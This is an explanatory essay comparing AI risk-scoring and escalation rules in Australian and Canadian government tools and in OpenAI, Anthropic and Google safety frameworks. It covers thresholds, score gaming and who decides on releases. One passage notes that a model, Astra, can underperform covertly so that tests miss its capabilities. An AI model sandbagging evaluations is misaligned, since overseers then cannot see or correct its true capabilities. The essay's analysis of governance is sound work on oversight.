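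One use of scores is to decide what to examine first when time is short. Suppose a team has two weeks before a release, forty risks in its register and enough expert time to examine eight. Without scores, the team will probably examine the risks it understands best. Crude scores will get most of the serious risks into the first eight, and somebody can correct the list by hand. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the Australian state of New South Wales says its scoring spreadsheet cuts the time for an assessment from days to under 30 minutes and lets low-risk systems through quickly.

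The other job is to settle in advance who decides. People who have spent months on a model usually want to release it. If they can see the test results before choosing whether to tell the board, they may well find reasons not to. A rule written beforehand, such as "any High goes to the board", removes that choice.

### Australia's impact assessment tool

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets technology policy for Australia's federal government, requires agencies to assess AI projects that could do more than insignificant harm, that materially influence official decisions, or that deal with the public without human review. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement this requirement.

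Assessors rate eight categories of risk. For each, they choose a likelihood from rare to almost certain and a consequence from insignificant to severe. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) describes the consequences in words. These are shortened entries for three of the eight categories:

| Consequence | Harm to people, organisations or the environment | Privacy | Public confidence in government |
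|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Glitches with no real harm | Errors that expose nothing sensitive | Isolated issues, quickly explained |
| Minor | Isolated incidents, mild effects | Limited exposure, a small group | Brief public concern |
| Moderate | Noticeable harm to the public | A breach of a moderate amount of sensitive data | Moderate dissatisfaction |
| Major | Significant, possibly lasting harm | Serious misuse affecting a large part of the population | Widespread scepticism |
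| Severe | Widespread, profound harm | Exposure of a vast number of people | Profound distrust; the minister loses confidence in the agency |

The harm column has no numbers and doesn't mention deaths, so two assessors could easily put an attack that kills 50 people at different levels.

The assessors then read a rating off a matrix. This one comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, a page older than the current tool. The table sorts the consequence levels by the rating they get at each likelihood:

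| Likelihood | Rated Low | Rated Medium | Rated High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Insignificant to moderate | Major and severe | None |
| Unlikely | Insignificant and minor | Moderate and major | Severe |
| Possible | Insignificant | Minor and moderate | Major and severe |
| Likely | None | Insignificant to moderate | Major and severe |
| Almost certain | None | Insignificant and minor | Moderate to severe |

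On this matrix, row A (a user causes mass harm with the model's help) is possible and severe without the filter, so it rates High. With the filter it is rare and severe, so it rates Medium. Row B (a support chatbot gives wrong opening hours) is almost certain and insignificant, so it also rates Medium. The two rows' residual ratings tie again, but their inherent ratings differ.

The overall rating is the highest rating in any category, and when assessors disagree, they use the higher rating. Suppose an agency is planning a chatbot that advises people on benefit claims, and seven of its eight categories are rated Low or Medium. In the eighth, privacy, the assessors agree that a breach would be major but disagree about whether it is unlikely, which would make the rating Medium, or possible, which would make it High. Privacy is therefore rated High, and so is the whole project. Averaging the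 eight categories would have hidden the disagreement.

The overall rating then decides what happens next:

| Overall inherent rating | Consequence for the agency |
|---|---|
| Low | An approving officer can accept the risks and end the assessment there |
| Medium | The agency completes the full assessment, changes the project until it rates Low, or drops it; it should also consider putting a board or senior executive in charge |
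| High | The Medium duties apply, and a board or senior executive must govern the project; the agency also reports its reasons, planned mitigations and residual risks to its accountable official |

These duties come from the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *Threshold assessment outcome* and *AI use case impact assessment*. An agency that decides to deploy a project rated High must also report it to the DTA and review it at least every 12 months. Agencies may use their own process instead if it produces the same or a higher rating.

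Erring upwards can require more assessment than the harm warrants. A government chatbot that regularly gives wrong opening hours would be rated Medium, so the agency would have to complete a full assessment because someone might waste a trip. That is tolerable if the assessment is short, but officials who have to fill in eight more sections about opening hours may take the next form less seriously.

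### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada adds points together instead of taking the worst rating. Federal departments complete a questionnaire before they automate official decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. The current version, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169:

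| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The department deducts 15% from a project's raw score if its mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the 77 available points, and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the project is assigned.

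The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level. The table shows some of them as they stood before the June 2025 amendments. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the amendments strengthened senior-level accountability, among other changes.

| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
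|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Not required | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Not required | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a department plans to automate decisions on a housing grant and gets a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169, or Level III. With 61 of 77 mitigation points (79%), the score gets no deduction and stays at Level III. With 62 points (80.5%), it falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, which is 45%, or Level II. The department then no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a human to make the final decision.

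Mitigation has a smaller effect on most projects. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise benefit claims show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The project received no deduction, so its final score was also 30, which put it at Level I. Because the deduction is capped, a project with a raw score of 152 or more stays at Level IV even with full marks for mitigation.

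Capping the deduction is a sensible precaution against exaggerated controls, but the all-or-nothing threshold at 80% is hard to defend. A project gets no deduction with 61 points and the full deduction with 62, and further points add nothing. It can also earn the deduction without any points for consultation, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points in total.

Adding points can also leave a system with the maximum impact score at Level II. A system with all 52 points for impact and all 8 for the decision, but none elsewhere, would score 36%. It would need about 27 more points, from questions about matters such as data and project management, to reach Level III. Under the Australian rule, one High category is enough to escalate.

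Australian assessors who are unsure choose the higher rating, but Canadian assessors who don't know an answer must select the lowest-scoring option. If the housing team couldn't answer three questions worth three points each, its raw score would fall from 90 to 81, which is 48% of the maximum, and the project would drop to Level II because its owners knew less about it. The Australian rule is much better, particularly for new systems, where many answers are unknown.

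### Escalating on inherent or residual risk

After a trial, Australia changed which risk rating triggers escalation. In 2024 the Digital Transformation Agency piloted an earlier draft of its assessment tool with 21 volunteer agencies. The draft's *Threshold assessment* told officials to rate risks "accounting for any risk mitigations and treatments". In the current tool, the inherent rating, with only baseline controls in place, determines who gets involved. Officials record the residual rating later.

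Under the Western Australian Government's AI Assurance Framework, a project goes to the state's AI Advisory Board if the residual rating for any risk, after mitigations, is mid-range or higher. A project also goes to the board if it costs more than $5 million or draws on a particular state fund.

Consider a company that sends any row scoring 10 or more to its board. Row A has an inherent score of 15 and a residual score of 5.

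| Trigger | Filter works as rated | Filter barely works |
|---|---|---|
| Residual score of 10 or more | Row A stays with the team | Row A stays with the team, because the register still shows 5 |
| Inherent score of 10 or more | Row A goes to the board | Row A goes to the board |

Supporters of the residual trigger have a good case when the filter works, because residual risk is the risk the public faces. A team has less reason to spend a year improving its filter if it will then face the same board meeting and paperwork as a team with no filter. Boards also have limited time, and they may start approving cases without reading them if every dangerous capability goes to them indefinitely. Inherent risk is also ambiguous unless the register lists the controls that assessors left out when scoring it.

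The argument for escalating on the inherent score rests on the right-hand column. The residual score is low because somebody rated the filter highly. If that rating is wrong, the low score also prevents the review that might have caught the mistake. Under the residual rule, the board would see row A only after the team had found its own error.

Suppose a company has 20 rows with the top impact rating, and its assessors consider the controls on all of them strong, but two of those controls are weak. Under the residual trigger, the board reviews none of the 20 rows and misses both weak controls. Under the inherent trigger, it spends three hours on each row, or 60 hours in total, and has a chance to find both. That time is worth spending on risks like row A, but the same review would be excessive for 500 rows about opening hours, so inherent impact should trigger a review only at the top of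 the scale.

Good controls can still reduce the review work under that rule. The inherent impact determines who reviews the case, and the residual score determines how much they have to do. The board might spend twenty minutes on a row with a recently tested filter, but spend an afternoon on one with an untested filter or send it back.

OpenAI's process already works roughly this way. When a model crosses a capability threshold, which describes the model before safeguards, the case goes to senior people, who judge the residual risk. As at Google, though, a capability that the tests miss never reaches that review, and such a miss is easier to imagine because Astra can underperform covertly.

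### Who decides at the AI companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges the test results and safeguards but can only make recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation.

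The board's Safety and Security Committee is above them and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in its *Update on safety and security practices* that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The machine learning professor Zico Kolter chairs the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked on testing frontier models at the US government's AI testing centre, would join.

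Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They approve each Risk Report and any release plans that follow from it. They then send the report, with internal criticism attached, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted version.

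If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning that rivals' models already pose similar dangers, the decision escalates to the board and the trust, which must both approve the report. This trigger is clever because it depends on the type of argument instead of a score, and it targets the argument that companies can most easily abuse. Somebody still has to judge whether marginal risk played "a major role", and the policy gives no guidance on how.

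Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research, so the company's judgement that Fable 5.2 is below that threshold also affects whether an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic can commission reviews anyway, and these can be blunt, as METR's critique of its February report was. But under the policy, reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and then have 30 days to comment, so their findings will usually arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

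Google's framework leaves approval to an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index finds it unclear which body inside Google could halt a release independently of executive leadership.

The risk management literature separates these roles more strictly. Campos and colleagues recommend a risk owner who is personally responsible for a particular risk, board-level oversight of senior management's decisions, and an audit function that is shielded from peer pressure and can challenge those decisions.

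| Role | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the risk | Chief executive or a delegate | An "appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversees that decision | Board and its safety committee, which can reverse it | Unclear from outside | Board and trust, usually informed afterwards |
| Audits it | Outside experts, if the advisory group wants them | The index recommends an independent audit | Outside reviewers in some cases; a yearly outside check of procedure |

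OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits none of the three roles. It can't oversee the executives who appoint it, and its members are company leaders who feel the same commercial pressure as everyone else. It gives useful expert advice, but readers who see its name in an announcement might assume it can stop a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a different problem, since the same person approves releases and interprets the policy. Complaints about the officer's conduct can go to a board member, which helps.

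When a chief executive accepts every severe risk, nobody lower down is personally responsible for row A's filter. If each severe row had a named owner, row A's owner would at least have a strong reason to ask when the filter was last tested.

### How scores go wrong in use

Assessors often credit controls before anyone has tested them. Under the Australian guidance, officials list mitigations that "have been or will be applied" and explain how these influenced the residual rating, so a planned control can lower the score. At OpenAI and Anthropic the controls existed, but the isolation around the July tests failed and the bioweapon classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations. Assessors can fix this by keeping the residual score equal to the inherent score until a test shows that the control works and covers all the relevant use. They can list planned controls in a separate column.

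People also adjust scores to get under a threshold. A Canadian team that scores 61 mitigation points has an obvious reason to recheck its answers, and even an honest team would do so. An Australian assessor can lower the rating for a major consequence from High to Medium by writing "unlikely" instead of "possible". The World Privacy Forum (2024), an American research group, points out that Canada's tool and several others rely on self-assessment.

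Two checks help catch scores that were adjusted to stay below a threshold. Someone with no stake in the project can rescore every case that lands close to the line, and the organisation can compare scores across all its projects. If 14 projects score just below a threshold and three score just above it, some of the 14 scores were probably adjusted. Canada adds some outside pressure by making departments publish their final results, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside review from Level II upwards.

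The second is to use triggers that are hard to manipulate. Western Australia's cost limit doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the risk. New South Wales automatically rates a public chatbot as high-risk if it collects sensitive personal information or influences advice. For an AI developer, an equivalent rule might send every release of model weights to the board, whatever its score. Such rules will sometimes escalate a harmless project, but a team can't avoid them by arguing for a lower score.

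Scores also stay in the register long after the facts have changed. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, then review it on a schedule. Australian agencies must revalidate an assessment after a material change, and the DTA advises them to watch for changes they didn't make, such as a supplier's update. That advice matters a lot for a chatbot built on another company's model. But only High projects have a fixed review interval, which is 12 months. That is a long time to go without rechecking a filter when testers have found new universal jailbreaks within hours.

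An expiry date for a low score is a better remedy than a reminder. Row A's entry already reopens after six months. If its residual likelihood also automatically reset to 3 then, the owner would have to do some work to keep the low score. Under most systems, the low score stays in place until somebody objects.

### When judgement excuses a decision already made

Tight rules about scores can shift the real decision to a less constrained step, such as judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, that finding rests partly on test results and partly on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A conscientious group needs that freedom, but it also lets a group that has already chosen a launch date explain away an awkward result. An outsider reading the announcement couldn't tell which had happened.

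For the AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers found that the companies' frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. They want OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its advisory group, and to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside. They also want Google DeepMind to set measurable thresholds and Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

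Their complaint about timing is the most serious. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain limits. A company that rewrites a limit as its models get close to it may have learned that the limit was wrong, or may simply want to continue. The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group, and its grades average expert opinions using weights each reviewer chose. The complaint may still be right, but the grades show how hard it is to assess safety without relying on judgement.

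The companies have reasonable arguments for flexibility. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which mitigations will be enough. Its experience supports this, since its research tests became so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. A threshold score set on those tests a year earlier would have been useless by then. A model can also score too high by remembering the answers, as Astra may have done on known browser flaws. Judgement has also sometimes been stricter than the written definition, as with Astra's Critical rating.

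Anthropic concedes that, under its approach, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should eventually judge the arguments in these assessments, ideally under national regulation.

Measurable thresholds and flexibility are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Campos and colleagues propose setting thresholds in pairs, one for the danger and one for the controls. For row A, if the model beats expert virologists at fixing failed laboratory protocols, the controls might have to be strong enough that red teamers need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If the developer can't meet the second threshold, it stops until it can. Both thresholds are invented for this example, and experts would disagree about them. A developer could still publish its thresholds before testing and change them later, provided it gave its reasons and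 dated the change.

OpenAI says it lets leaders act without the advisory group so that the group can't "filibuster". This is a good reason to let leaders stop a release, because in an emergency, such as a public jailbreak on a Sunday night, they should be able to withdraw a model without waiting for a meeting. It doesn't justify letting them start a release against the group's advice. OpenAI could keep the first power and require the board's safety committee to approve any use of the second. Removing this override entirely would achieve less than it seems to, because leaders choose the group's members every year and could replace the ones who said no.

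Companies could log every decision that departed from what the test results indicated and record whether it favoured release or caution. The log should contain some of each. If the two were equally likely, ten departures in a row in favour of release would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The odds in practice wouldn't be even, since flawed tests may err more often in one direction, but after ten in a row the board ought to ask whether anyone is still exercising judgement.
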